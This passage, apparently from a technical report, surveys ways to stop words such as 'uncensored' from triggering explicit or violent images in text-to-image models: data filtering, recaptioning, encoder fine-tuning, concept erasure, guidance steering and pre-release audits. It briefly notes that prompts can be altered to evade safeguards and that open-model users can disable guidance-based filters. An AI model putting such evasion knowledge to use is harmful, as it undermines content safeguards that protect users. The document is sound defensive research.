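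The best evidence that word lists also remove non-sexual pages comes from C4, a collection of web pages used to train the language model T5. Its makers dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist, which others had written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 groups by topic. The largely sexual groups contained only 31 per cent of the pages. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

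The list also removed material about minority groups. Of the identity words the researchers tested, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample of these pages, the researchers judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

The list also removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned these dialect labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The researchers recommend against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

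Permission words don't name groups of people, so a blocklist of them might do less of this kind of harm. But "explicit" and "adult" appear in many ordinary captions, which the blocklist would also remove. Developers often use several filters in a row, so these losses would add to those from other filters. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering, which isn't designed to detect explicit content, also removes captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities at a higher rate than captions with other identity words.

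Filtering the text also misses many explicit captions. CommonPool's creators used a classifier to remove them, but Hong and colleagues estimate that roughly 7 million remain among the dataset's 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

The source of a page may be a better guide to whether it is explicit than its words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering web text by address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. For image captions, this method could remove captions containing "uncensored" from adult websites and keep those from a wartime archive. It would miss explicit images on general sites, so it works best alongside an image classifier.

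### Replacing alt-text with machine-written captions

A captioning model writes a new description of each training image, which replaces the alt-text. Developers do this mainly because alt-text is often wrong or incomplete, but the replacement also removes most permission words. *BlendFusion* (2026) instructs a captioning model to describe only what is clearly observable, in short, neutral and concrete terms. A caption that follows these instructions might mention a violinist, a stage and a red curtain, but there is no reason for it to say that the picture is uncensored.

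Recaptioning is now common. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reduced about 10 billion raw pairs to 1.3 billion and wrote captions at several levels of detail. MOSS-Image also recaptioned its LAION data, and Microsoft recaptioned the images for Lens.

Such captions rarely contain "uncensored", so if a generator is trained only on them, any effect the word still has must come from the encoder or from related words in the captions, such as "nude". This makes the paired-prompt test easier to interpret.

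The auditor should still count the permission words in the new captions. A captioning model may copy "uncut" from a film poster or "18+" from a sign. The words could also return if developers keep part of the original alt-text or give it to the captioning model as a hint.

Recaptioning leaves explicit images in the training data and may give them more accurate captions, which would make the generator better at drawing nudity when a prompt asks for it. If the captioning model avoids sexual language, it could describe nude pictures as "intimate" or "artistic", and the generator could learn to draw nudity for those words. Dropping explicit images before recaptioning avoids both problems, to the extent that the image filter is accurate.

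### Rebalancing the word's examples

Rebalancing keeps the word in the captions but changes which images it appears with. In the invented collection, 60 per cent of the images captioned "uncensored" are explicit, compared with 3 per cent of all images. Lowering the first figure to 3 per cent would take 380,000 more harmless images with the word in their captions. Nearly every ordinary photograph is uncensored, so the developer could add the word to existing captions, as in "an uncensored photo of a bridge".

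The developer could instead give the 12,000 explicit images less weight in training. If each counted about a fiftieth as much as a harmless image, explicit images would also make up about 3 per cent of the weighted total. This avoids artificial captions but leaves the model only 8,000 harmless examples to learn from. Violent images need a separate calculation.

The best-documented case of reweighting is OpenAI's attempt to undo the bias that its filters had introduced. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, and multiplied the training loss for each remaining image by

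$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a 0.8 probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$. Images of kinds the filter had often removed therefore counted for more. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank from 14 and 6 per cent to about 1 per cent each. OpenAI used a simple classifier that would recognise broad kinds of image without learning the filter's exact rule.

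This reweighting could restore part of the link between a permission word such as "uncensored" and explicit images. The images most similar to those the filter removed include swimwear, lingerie and any explicit images it missed, and these could receive some of the largest weights. "Uncensored" probably appears with such images more often than most words do. The developer should count the permission words again with the weights applied, as OpenAI did for "woman" and "man".

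Developers also add images to fill gaps in their data. Mage-Flow's developers, for instance, added pairs for rare concepts and unusual combinations, and artificial images of text in many fonts and languages. Developers could add harmless examples of "uncensored" in the same way, but these should not include the held-out words.

### The association that remains in the encoder

The main objection to all four changes is that developers usually start with an encoder that someone else trained and keep it frozen. If that encoder already places "uncensored" near "nude", cleaning the generator's training data won't change that.

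One reply is that a generator never trained on explicit images hasn't learned what nude bodies look like, so it can't draw them well even when the encoder links a prompt to nudity. If this is right, removing the images would be enough, and the encoder's association would do no visible harm.

Stable Diffusion 2 can't settle this, because its text encoder changed along with the filter. According to Fortune, Mostaque said that the model responded less to artists' names because of changes in how it encodes text, and that the company hadn't filtered out the artists. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) tested several versions on the I2P prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures that classifiers marked as inappropriate.

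| Model | Filtering of sexual images | Text encoder | Sexual prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | CLIP | 29 | 38 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Strict | OpenCLIP | 23 | 36 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Looser | OpenCLIP | 22 | 35 |
| MultiFusion | None | MultiFusion's own | 22 | 31 |

MultiFusion combines the generator from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a different encoder. It did at least as well as the filtered models, although its generator had trained on unfiltered images. This supports the objection, because it suggests that the encoder strongly affects how often explicit pictures appear. However, MultiFusion's developers also had to adapt the generator to the new encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

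Brack and colleagues conclude that filtering reduced sexual pictures only slightly. They argue that developers should keep inappropriate images in the training data so that the model can learn what to avoid when instructed. But many of the I2P prompts for sexual content may have asked for something suggestive. The prompts that put a nationality before "body" don't request nudity, so they are a closer test of permission words. The much larger drop on those prompts suggests that filtering has a greater benefit, although the new encoder may account for part of the drop.

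*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that version 2.1 still produced nudity and concluded that simple filtering is not enough. That conclusion is fair for this model, but version 2.1 finished training with the looser filter, so its results can't show what a strict filter would achieve.

The reply also depends on how completely the filter works. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained generators from scratch with a frozen encoder. The generators could still draw a filtered subject, because even the best detector missed about 6 per cent of the images of it. By contrast, Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't draw a cartoon character created after the model was trained. The encoder didn't know the character either, so this doesn't show what happens when an encoder knows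 a subject and the generator doesn't. In the invented collection, a filter that caught 95 per cent of explicit images would leave 150,000, which may be enough for a generator to learn from.

The objection is weaker for some encoders. T5 was trained on C4, and C4's blocklist had already removed many sexual pages. Pages that used "uncensored" without a blocked word would have stayed in, and there seem to be no published measurements of how strongly T5 associates "uncensored" with explicit content.

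A direct test would use one frozen encoder and two generators, both trained on machine-written captions without permission words, but only one of them on explicit images. If "uncensored" led to nudity in the generator trained on explicit images, the link would be coming from the encoder. If the word didn't lead to nudity in the other generator, the reply that removing the images is enough would be correct. The generators needn't be large, since Creţu and colleagues got recognisable pictures from models trained on 2.3 million images.

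Until someone runs that test, the safest choice is probably to combine image filtering and machine-written captions with some harmless pictures whose captions include permission words. Those pictures can counteract a frozen encoder's association by training the generator to draw a bridge or a violinist when it receives the embedding of "uncensored". With filtering and recaptioning alone, the generator never trains on that embedding. This matters most for open models, because other people can fine-tune them on explicit pictures. If the encoder still placed "uncensored" near "nude", the word could then lead to nudity even if the fine-tuning captions never included it.

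## Removing the link by editing the encoder or steering the generator

Better training data only helps future models. If a finished model links "uncensored" to nudity, its developer can edit the text encoder, edit the generator, or steer the generator while it makes a picture. All of these take far less compute than training a new model. But most published methods are designed to suppress explicit pictures in general, and none of the studies below reports results for permission words. A developer therefore has to work out whether a method can weaken one word's link to explicit content without also removing that content.

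### Projecting out a direction

The simplest edit removes a single direction from an embedding. Suppose a developer has trained a linear probe to separate explicit descriptions from harmless ones. The probe's weights define a direction $g$, scaled to length 1. For an embedding $u$, projection subtracts the part that lies along $g$:

$$u'=u-(u\cdot g)\,g$$

As a three-dimensional example with invented numbers, let "uncensored" be $u=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and the explicit direction be $g=(1,0,0)$. Then $u\cdot g=0.6$, and subtracting the component along $g$ gives $u'=(0,0.8,0)$. The word's cosine similarity to $g$ falls from 0.6 to 0, so a test that used only this direction would show the link as completely removed.

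A suggestive word such as "sultry" could have the embedding $r=(0.8,0.6,0)$. Its similarity to "uncensored" was $0.6\times0.8+0.8\times0.6=0.96$. After the projection, the dot product is 0.48 and $u'$ has length 0.8, so the similarity is $0.48/0.8=0.6$. "Uncensored" is still fairly close to a word with a large component along the explicit direction. If the developer applies the projection to every word, "sultry" becomes $(0,0.6,0)$ and its similarity to "uncensored" rises to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the effect would be less extreme, but words that resemble each other in other ways will stay close together.

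*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found this in real word embeddings. It examined a well-known method that removes a gender direction from all words that aren't gendered by definition. Afterwards "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the edit, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier recovered a word's original association 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent using the unedited embeddings. It reached 96.5 per cent on embeddings from another method, which tried to confine gender to one coordinate during training.

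These words started with the strongest associations, and the classifier could draw curved boundaries between the groups. Weaker associations are probably harder to recover. But an image generator is also a nonlinear network, so it might still respond to the association that remains in "uncensored" after a projection.

In a later paper, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed several directions from CLIP's embeddings of face photographs. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process on what was left. Removing one direction lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting gender only from 94.7 to 92.9 per cent. Removing five lowered it to 67.7 per cent, and removing ten lowered it to 59.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. An earlier method, which overwrote the 100 coordinates that best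 predicted gender, left the probe's accuracy at 94.0 per cent.

Removing more directions can also damage other information. Removing ten age directions cut the accuracy for gender to 55.5 per cent and for race from 71.4 to 30.8 per cent, although removing ten gender directions hardly affected the probes for race and age. Explicitness might similarly overlap with harmless things such as beaches, wrestling or surgery. A developer should therefore retrain the probe after each removal and also run other probes, such as one that detects whether a scene contains a person.

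The developer also has to decide which embeddings to edit. A projection applied to every prompt weakens "nude" as well as "uncensored", so it suppresses explicit content in general. Editing only the embedding at the permission word leaves "nude" alone, but in CLIP the end markers would still contain information copied from the permission word.

The generator may also handle edited embeddings badly, because it learned to draw from the original ones. Zhang and colleagues compared social bias in CLIP's text and image embeddings and found that removing the bias from only one of the two often damages the match between them. The methods in the next part address this by training the encoder to keep the embeddings of harmless prompts unchanged.

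### Fine-tuning the encoder

The method in *Safe-CLIP* needs pairs of safe and unsafe captions. The researchers started with ordinary photo captions and used a language model to write an unsafe version of each, covering 20 categories including nudity, blood and theft. An image generator then illustrated the unsafe captions. This produced 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption, its photograph, an unsafe caption and an unsafe picture.

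During training, a frozen copy of the original encoder, $T_0$, supplies the targets for the new encoder, $T$. For a safe caption $t$ and its unsafe version $t^*$, the part of the loss that involves only text is

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\cos\big(T(t^*),T_0(t)\big)-\cos\big(T(t),T_0(t)\big)$$

The first term pulls the unsafe caption's embedding toward the safe caption's original embedding. The second keeps the safe caption's embedding where it was. Two contrastive losses do the same across text and images. One matches unsafe captions with safe photographs, and the other keeps safe captions matched with their own photographs. The researchers trained the image encoder in the same way, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder.

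On the I2P prompts, which people wrote for Stable Diffusion, the share of pictures that classifiers marked as inappropriate fell from 24.8 to 15.9 per cent for sexual prompts and from 43.7 to 26.7 per cent for violent ones. On new captions written like the training captions, it fell from 24.4 to 4.1 per cent for sexual captions and from 30.4 to 3.9 per cent for violent ones. The encoder evidently redirects captions in that style much better than the prompts people actually write. "An uncensored photo of a violinist" would be even further from the training captions, because it doesn't describe anything unsafe.

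The training also damaged unrelated knowledge. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) tested how well several versions of CLIP could classify photographs from 11 datasets by comparing them with category names. The original averaged 74.3 per cent accuracy and Safe-CLIP 52.2 per cent. A version fine-tuned only on the safe captions and photographs scored 67.3 per cent, so about 7 points of the loss came from fine-tuning on the safe data and another 15 from redirecting unsafe content.

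Yousaf and colleagues blame poorly matched pairs. In one pair, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe caption describes a cake next to some fruit. Their method searches the dataset for the safe caption most similar to each unsafe one. For the gun caption, it finds one about a child sitting at a table with food. The method also changes the contrastive loss. Safe-CLIP pushes an unsafe caption away from every other safe photograph in the batch, even one that would be a good match, whereas SafeR-CLIP pushes it away only from its own unsafe picture. Training starts with the most similar pairs and adds harder ones later.

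These changes raised the classification average to 60.2 per cent, which is 8 points above Safe-CLIP but still 14 below the original. On I2P, the new encoder reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 37.1 to 16.0 per cent, almost the same as the 16.1 per cent for Safe-CLIP retrained under the same conditions.

Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, do nearly the opposite. Their method, DES, redirects each unsafe prompt toward the safe prompt that resembles it least, on the theory that a larger distortion is harder to get around. It also subtracts a multiple of the embedding of "nudity", $n$, from the safe prompt's embedding, $s$, so the target is

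$$y=s-\lambda\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

Training then combines three losses. One moves unsafe prompts to their targets, another keeps safe prompts at their original positions, and the third moves the word "nudity" to the embedding of an empty prompt. Training on 6,911 pairs of prompts took 90 seconds.

Ahn and Jung tested DES on prompts that other researchers had designed to get past safeguards. The share that produced nudity fell from 78.0 to 0.5 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder, they trained each encoder separately, and the share fell from 56.4 to 8.9 per cent in the results table (9.5 in the abstract). These are strong results for suppressing nudity, but the prompts were meant to produce it.

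DES could be a poor fit for permission words. Its loss limits how far safe prompts move, but does so less strongly for prompts closer to "nudity". That helps with suggestive prompts, but if the encoder already places "uncensored railway timetable" near "nudity", that prompt gets less protection than other harmless prompts.

Reducing violent pictures required additional training, for which Ahn and Jung added 8,931 pairs about violence and illegal acts and replaced "nudity" in the last loss with "nudity, blood, politics". The share of inappropriate pictures from I2P's violent prompts fell from 41.9 to 4.2 per cent. However, this version's pictures matched harmless prompts less well than those from the version trained only on sexual content.

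### Steering the generator and changing its weights

Safe Latent Diffusion leaves both networks unchanged and alters the guidance. At each step, the generator makes a third noise prediction, using a text $s$ that names unsafe concepts, and the system steers away from it. In simplified form, the rule is

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon(z)+(1+w)\,[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)]-\mu\,[\epsilon(z,s)-\epsilon(z)]$$

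The first two terms are ordinary guidance toward the prompt $c$, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the last term pushes away from the unsafe text. If "uncensored" and the unsafe text push the picture in similar directions, the last term partly cancels the word's effect. *Safe-CLIP* compares three of the method's preset strengths against its own encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again measuring the percentage of inappropriate pictures.

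| Method | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 43.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 15.9 | 26.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 13.9 | 32.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 8.9 | 23.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 7.8 | 18.8 |

Combining the two methods helped at the weak setting but hardly at all at the strong one, where the average over all prompts fell from 13.5 to 13.0 per cent.

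Anyone who runs an open model can switch this guidance off. Concept erasure is harder to bypass because it changes the generator's weights. A method called ESD starts with a frozen copy of the generator, $\epsilon_0$, and a concept $c$ such as "nudity", then trains the new generator to predict

$$\epsilon_0(z)-\eta\,[\epsilon_0(z,c)-\epsilon_0(z)]$$

when it receives $c$. This is guidance in reverse. The generator learns to move away from the concept by an amount that depends on $\eta$, and no extra prediction is necessary when it makes a picture.

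Erasing "uncensored" in this way would be a mistake because the generator would learn to draw the opposite of whatever it associates with the word, which might mean black bars and blurred faces. A better target is the frozen generator's prediction for the same prompt with "uncensored" replaced by a neutral adjective, because the word should have no effect on explicitness.

A developer may also be able to redirect a word without gradual training. The generator computes its keys and values by multiplying each token's embedding by a matrix. A developer can solve directly for a new matrix that makes "uncensored" act like a neutral word while changing the results for other words as little as possible. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses this approach. With CLIP, the edit would also have to cover the end markers.

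Ahn and Jung compared several of these methods on I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table counts only detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks, while their totals also include feet, bellies and armpits. The last two columns are for ordinary captions. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. A higher CLIP score is better.

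| Method | Part changed | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 369 | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | Guidance | 203 | 31.38 | 24.61 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 154 | 17.49 | 25.73 |
| UCE | Generator | 79 | 16.99 | 26.16 |
| ESD | Generator | 28 | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1 | 15.44 | 25.52 |

Safe-CLIP lowers the quality of generated pictures much less than one would expect from its classification scores. Those scores depend on both of CLIP's encoders and on categories that seldom appear in ordinary captions, so a developer should measure picture quality directly.

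Such rankings depend heavily on the test. In this one, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting left more nudity than Safe-CLIP did, but the *Safe-CLIP* paper reported the reverse. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also tested the strong setting on sexual prompts, and the share of unsafe pictures fell only from 72.6 to 56.2 per cent. The three papers used different classifiers and selections of prompts. A developer should run a paired-prompt test on their own model before using any of these tables to choose a method for permission words.

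### Learned safety prompts and reinforcement learning

Jing and colleagues' method, PromptSafe, adds a learned embedding that doesn't correspond to any real word to the front of the prompt. To train it, the researchers had a language model rewrite unsafe prompts as safe ones with similar meanings, and kept 572 pairs. For each pair, training adjusts the embedding so that the generator's noise prediction for the unsafe prompt moves closer to its prediction for the safe one and away from its original prediction. A second loss keeps the predictions for safe prompts nearly the same with and without the embedding. The researchers trained one embedding for each of four categories, including sexual and violent content, and used all four together.

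A separate classifier, called a gate, estimates how risky each prompt is and scales the added embedding between zero and full strength. With this system, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 72.6 to 2.0 per cent for sexual prompts and from 38.2 to 2.4 per cent on average across the four categories. The CLIP score for harmless prompts fell only slightly, from 26.56 to 26.30.

The gate could score prompts with permission words too low or too high. The researchers trained it to separate unsafe prompts from ordinary photo captions, so it may give "an uncensored photo of a violinist" a low score and leave the prompt unprotected. It also uses CLIP's embeddings, so if CLIP associates "uncensored" with nudity, the gate may give "uncensored railway timetable" a high score and alter a harmless picture. An auditor can check for both errors by recording the gate's score for every test prompt.

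Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, base the strength of the correction on the picture as it develops. Their system makes an early estimate of the finished picture every few steps, and a small network scores that estimate for unsafe content. Another small network, called the policy, then chooses an action $a$ between 0 and 1, and the system changes the noise prediction to

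$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{base}}-\kappa\,a\,d$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary guided prediction, $\kappa$ is a fixed scale and $d$ is an unsafe direction. The system calculates $d$ separately for each number in the prediction. If the user's prompt pushes a number up by 0.2 and an unsafe text pushes it up by 0.5, $d$ is 0.2. If they push in opposite directions, $d$ is zero. This keeps the correction tied to what the prompt itself contributes.

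The policy learns by trial and error. It receives rewards for making the picture safer, and penalties for intervening strongly or moving far from the original picture. At the end, it also receives a reward for a safe, attractive picture that matches the prompt. The generator's weights stay frozen.

On unaltered I2P prompts, this approach reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 41 to 21 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 44 to 23 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3. SAFREE, a method that needs no training, reached the same figures. The new approach did better than SAFREE on prompts altered to evade safeguards, where 17 per cent of its pictures in version 1.5 were inappropriate, compared with 20 per cent for SAFREE. Its pictures also had a better FID, so for ordinary users its advantage over SAFREE is mainly in picture quality.

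A policy that responds to the picture could still suit permission words well. It doesn't need a word list, so it could catch an effect from a word nobody thought to test. The picture for "uncensored railway timetable" should be nearly unchanged as long as it remains a timetable. But the policy would also suppress nudity that a user had openly asked for, and it can only be as accurate as the detectors used to train it.

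*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower intervention. The system compares a prompt with groups of harmful and harmless concepts. If the prompt matches a harmful concept, the system finds the part of the picture most closely related to that match and edits only that part. For example, if "uncensored" altered a violinist's clothing, the stage and the violin could stay as they were.

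### When the unsafe content is a word

Methods that work on explicit scenes may fail when the problem is a particular word. Kumar and colleagues studied pictures that contain offensive writing, such as an insult on a sign. They tested whether Safe-CLIP, ESD and AURA could stop models from drawing offensive words without harming their ability to draw harmless ones. AURA, which comes from work on language models, dampens the neurons most active during offensive output.

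Safe-CLIP and AURA damaged both kinds of writing. ESD seemed more selective, but it didn't work with the newer Stable Diffusion 3, so the researchers had to test it on version 1.4, which draws text badly anyway. These methods had learned to suppress scenes, and a sign with an insult looks much like any other sign.

Their own repair used pairs of prompts identical except for one word. They collected 437 offensive words and had a language model suggest a harmless replacement for each, similar in spelling or meaning, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". They then placed the words in 218 sentence templates and fine-tuned the two CLIP encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 so that each offensive prompt's embedding moved toward the original embedding of its harmless partner. They had also tried pushing offensive prompts away from their old embeddings, but the loss was too small to train on. They held out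 100 of the offensive words for testing.

The results depend on how one measures the damage. The table shows how many points the F1 score fell and how much the edit distance rose. The F1 score compares the characters in the picture with those in the requested word. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes between the requested word and the closest piece of text in the picture.

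| Method | F1 drop, harmless | F1 drop, offensive | Distance increase, harmless | Distance increase, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 32 | 37 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP | 24 | 33 | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| One-word pairs | 30 | 23 | 0.75 | 2.05 |

The one-word pairs affected offensive words almost three times as much as harmless ones when measured by edit distance, but did more damage to harmless words when measured by F1. Edit distance may be the fairer measure, because F1 also penalises extra text elsewhere in the picture, but the evidence that the repair was selective is mixed. One possible reason is that the repair's loss only moves offensive prompts and has no term to keep harmless ones in place, unlike the losses in Safe-CLIP and DES.

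### Why one-word pairs suit permission words

Pairs of this kind suit permission words better than insults, because the replacement for an insult on a sign is arbitrary, while a permission word has an obvious target. "An uncensored photo of a violinist" should produce much the same picture as "an ordinary photo of a violinist". The two prompts differ only in that word, so the training signal concerns only the word. In Safe-CLIP's data, the safe and unsafe captions often differ in several ways, and the training signal doesn't isolate the difference that matters.

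The text-only loss from Safe-CLIP would work with little change:

$$L=-\cos\big(T(p_w),T_0(p_n)\big)-\cos\big(T(q),T_0(q)\big)$$

Here $p_w$ is a prompt with a permission word, $p_n$ is the same prompt with a neutral adjective, and $q$ is any prompt whose meaning should stay the same. These $q$ prompts should include ordinary captions, phrases such as "uncut diamond", and the positive controls, "nude" and "bloody". Including the controls in the loss prevents training from reducing the effect of "uncensored" by erasing the encoder's representation of nudity.

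The loss should cover every embedding the generator receives, not just the summary embedding, so the neutral adjective should have the same number of tokens as the permission word. The prompts should also vary in wording, because an encoder trained only on "an uncensored photo of" might learn just that template, as ConCLIP did with negation.

The training prompts contain nothing explicit, so neither the developer nor the annotators have to create or look at explicit material until they test the result. The pairs, including the prompts $q$, must not contain the held-out words.

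Even if the link lies in the generator, moving the embedding of "uncensored photo" to that of "ordinary photo" should remove most of the effect. But "unfiltered cider" has to keep a distinct embedding, so if the generator produces nudity for that prompt, the developer can instead train the generator to predict for it what it originally predicted for "cloudy cider".

### Choosing a repair

Positive controls such as "nude" show how broad a repair is. If "uncensored" loses its effect but "nude" still produces explicit images, the repair has changed one word's association, whereas if both lose their effect, it has suppressed explicit content more generally.

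| Repair | What it targets | Expected effect on "nude" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word before the encoder receives it | One word | None |
| Fine-tuning on one-word pairs | One word, and perhaps similar ones | Small, if the loss protects it |
| Projecting every prompt | A kind of content | Weaker |
| Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP or DES | A kind of content | Much weaker |
| ESD applied to "nudity" | A kind of content | Much weaker |
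| Safe Latent Diffusion, PromptSafe or reinforcement learning | A kind of content | Much weaker |

Deleting the word from the prompt is the easiest option, but it also removes the sediment from a picture of "unfiltered cider" and does nothing about words that aren't on the deletion list. It is best as a temporary measure.

A service that should never produce explicit pictures, such as a drawing app for schools, needs only to suppress all explicit content, even if the encoder's association remains. Broad suppression is also better when testing keeps revealing new words with the same effect, since a repair based on a list would always be incomplete. The developer still has to test the harmless phrases, because a broad method may respond to "uncensored" by altering pictures that were never explicit.

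A model for medical illustration, life drawing or war films must be able to draw some explicit content on request. Broad suppression would remove pictures its users need, so one-word pairs are the better starting point. A developer can also combine the two methods. For example, the developer of a storyboard tool that bans sexual pictures but allows violent ones could suppress all sexual content and use one-word pairs to stop "uncut" from adding blood to a picture of a picnic.

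A broad correction may do less harm if it is applied only where needed. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to social bias in image searches and classification. Its system corrects for bias only when a query's best match also seems closely tied to a trait such as gender. In one comparison, a method that applied the same projection to every query lowered CLIP's accuracy on a standard classification test from 68.3 to 65.1 per cent, while the selective method raised it to 70.4. Some of that gain must have come from another part of the system, which adjusts the encoder for each query to improve its matches. Selective correction could also help with permission words. A system could leave "unfiltered cider" alone and correct "unfiltered" only when the picture being generated starts to turn explicit.

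## Checking the removal before release

A developer who has repaired a model needs an acceptance test, a set of measurements with limits the model has to meet before release. The auditor sets these limits before running the original and repaired models on the same prompts and seeds.

| Step | What the auditor runs | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoder | Association scores and newly trained probes for every permission word | After an encoder repair, a word still scores well above the neutral adjectives |
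| 2. Pictures | The paired-prompt test, with new prompts as well as the old ones | The word could still raise the sexual or violent count by more than the limit |
| 3. Other words | The same test with held-out words, translations and misspellings | As in step 2 |
| 4. Harmless phrases | "Unfiltered cider", "uncut diamond" and similar phrases | The system refuses, or the picture no longer fits the phrase |
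| 5. General quality | Ordinary captions without permission words | The pictures look worse or follow the prompt less closely than the original model's |

If the repair was meant to affect only permission words, "nude" and "bloody" should also work as before.

The new prompts in step 2 should come from a different source than the prompts used for the repair. To test their encoder, Yousaf and colleagues built a set of 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe captions based on an image collection they hadn't used for their training data.

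To pass a word in step 2, the auditor should choose the largest acceptable increase, such as half a percentage point, and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real effect. If the detector flags three pictures only with the word and three only without it in 1,000 independent pairs, the interval runs from -0.48 to 0.48 percentage points, so the word just passes.

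A held-out word is useful for only one round. If "18+" fails and the developer adds it to the repair, the next round needs a new held-out word. The auditor also has to retest the whole list, because related concepts can interact when a developer erases them together (*HOSE*, 2026).

### When other words still have the effect

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran tests much like these on seven removal methods in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They used each method to suppress 33 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, including celebrities, cartoon characters and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts per concept. The table shows how five of the methods did on unsafe content. The first three columns of figures are percentages of pictures. "Related words" means pictures that correctly showed the meaning of a word close to the erased concept. Receler and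 MACE change the generator, as ESD and UCE do.

| Method | Unsafe, English prompts | Unsafe, translated prompts | Related words | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 32.2 | 60.9 | 13.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 33.9 | 8.0 | 54.1 | 17.8 |
| UCE | 60.3 | 24.8 | 57.1 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 34.3 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| Receler | 27.2 | 8.5 | 32.7 | 15.9 |
| MACE | 34.4 | 35.4 | 13.3 | 22.2 |

These figures probably reflect violence more than sex, because Moon and colleagues detected unsafe content with Q16, which misses most explicit sexual pictures.

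All seven methods reduced the share of pictures showing an erased celebrity to below 10 per cent, but none got unsafe content below 27 per cent. Moon and colleagues suspect this is because too many different words can lead to unsafe content. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that removal often worked for proper nouns but could be difficult for common nouns such as "cat" and "dog". Permission words are mostly everyday adjectives, so a method's success with celebrities is weak evidence that it will work on permission words.

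MACE nearly halved the share of unsafe images from English prompts but didn't reduce it for prompts translated into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The original model produced less unsafe content from the translations than from the English prompts, perhaps because it handles those languages less well. A low count in another language may therefore not be due to the repair, so the auditor needs a positive control in each language. Misspellings need their own test because "unfilterd" splits into different tokens from "unfiltered", and repairing one may not affect the other.

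Erasing a general term often leaves the specific ones intact. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced a vehicle at least 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent before. In another test, all the methods suppressed birds for the prompt "a bird", but the model still drew them for "a red bird". A repair for "uncensored photo" might likewise fail on "uncensored holiday photo", so the test prompts should vary in length and wording.

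The evidence on synonyms is mixed. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* reports that erasure with ESD and MACE carried over poorly to synonyms of the erased objects. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that ESD and UCE suppressed synonyms of erased objects, but also damaged the pictures for synonyms of objects they were supposed to keep. The two studies used different sets of objects. In the second, the original model's pictures for synonyms matched the intended object only 58.5 per cent of the time, so a low score after erasure can be misleading unless the auditor compares it with the original model's score.

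If the removal fails on held-out words, more varied training prompts may help. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that a single keyword covers too little of a concept. Instead of the keyword alone, they used prompts that placed it in many contexts, such as an actor's name followed by "waving". They report that existing methods then removed more of the target and did less damage elsewhere.

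### When the encoder score falls but the pictures don't change

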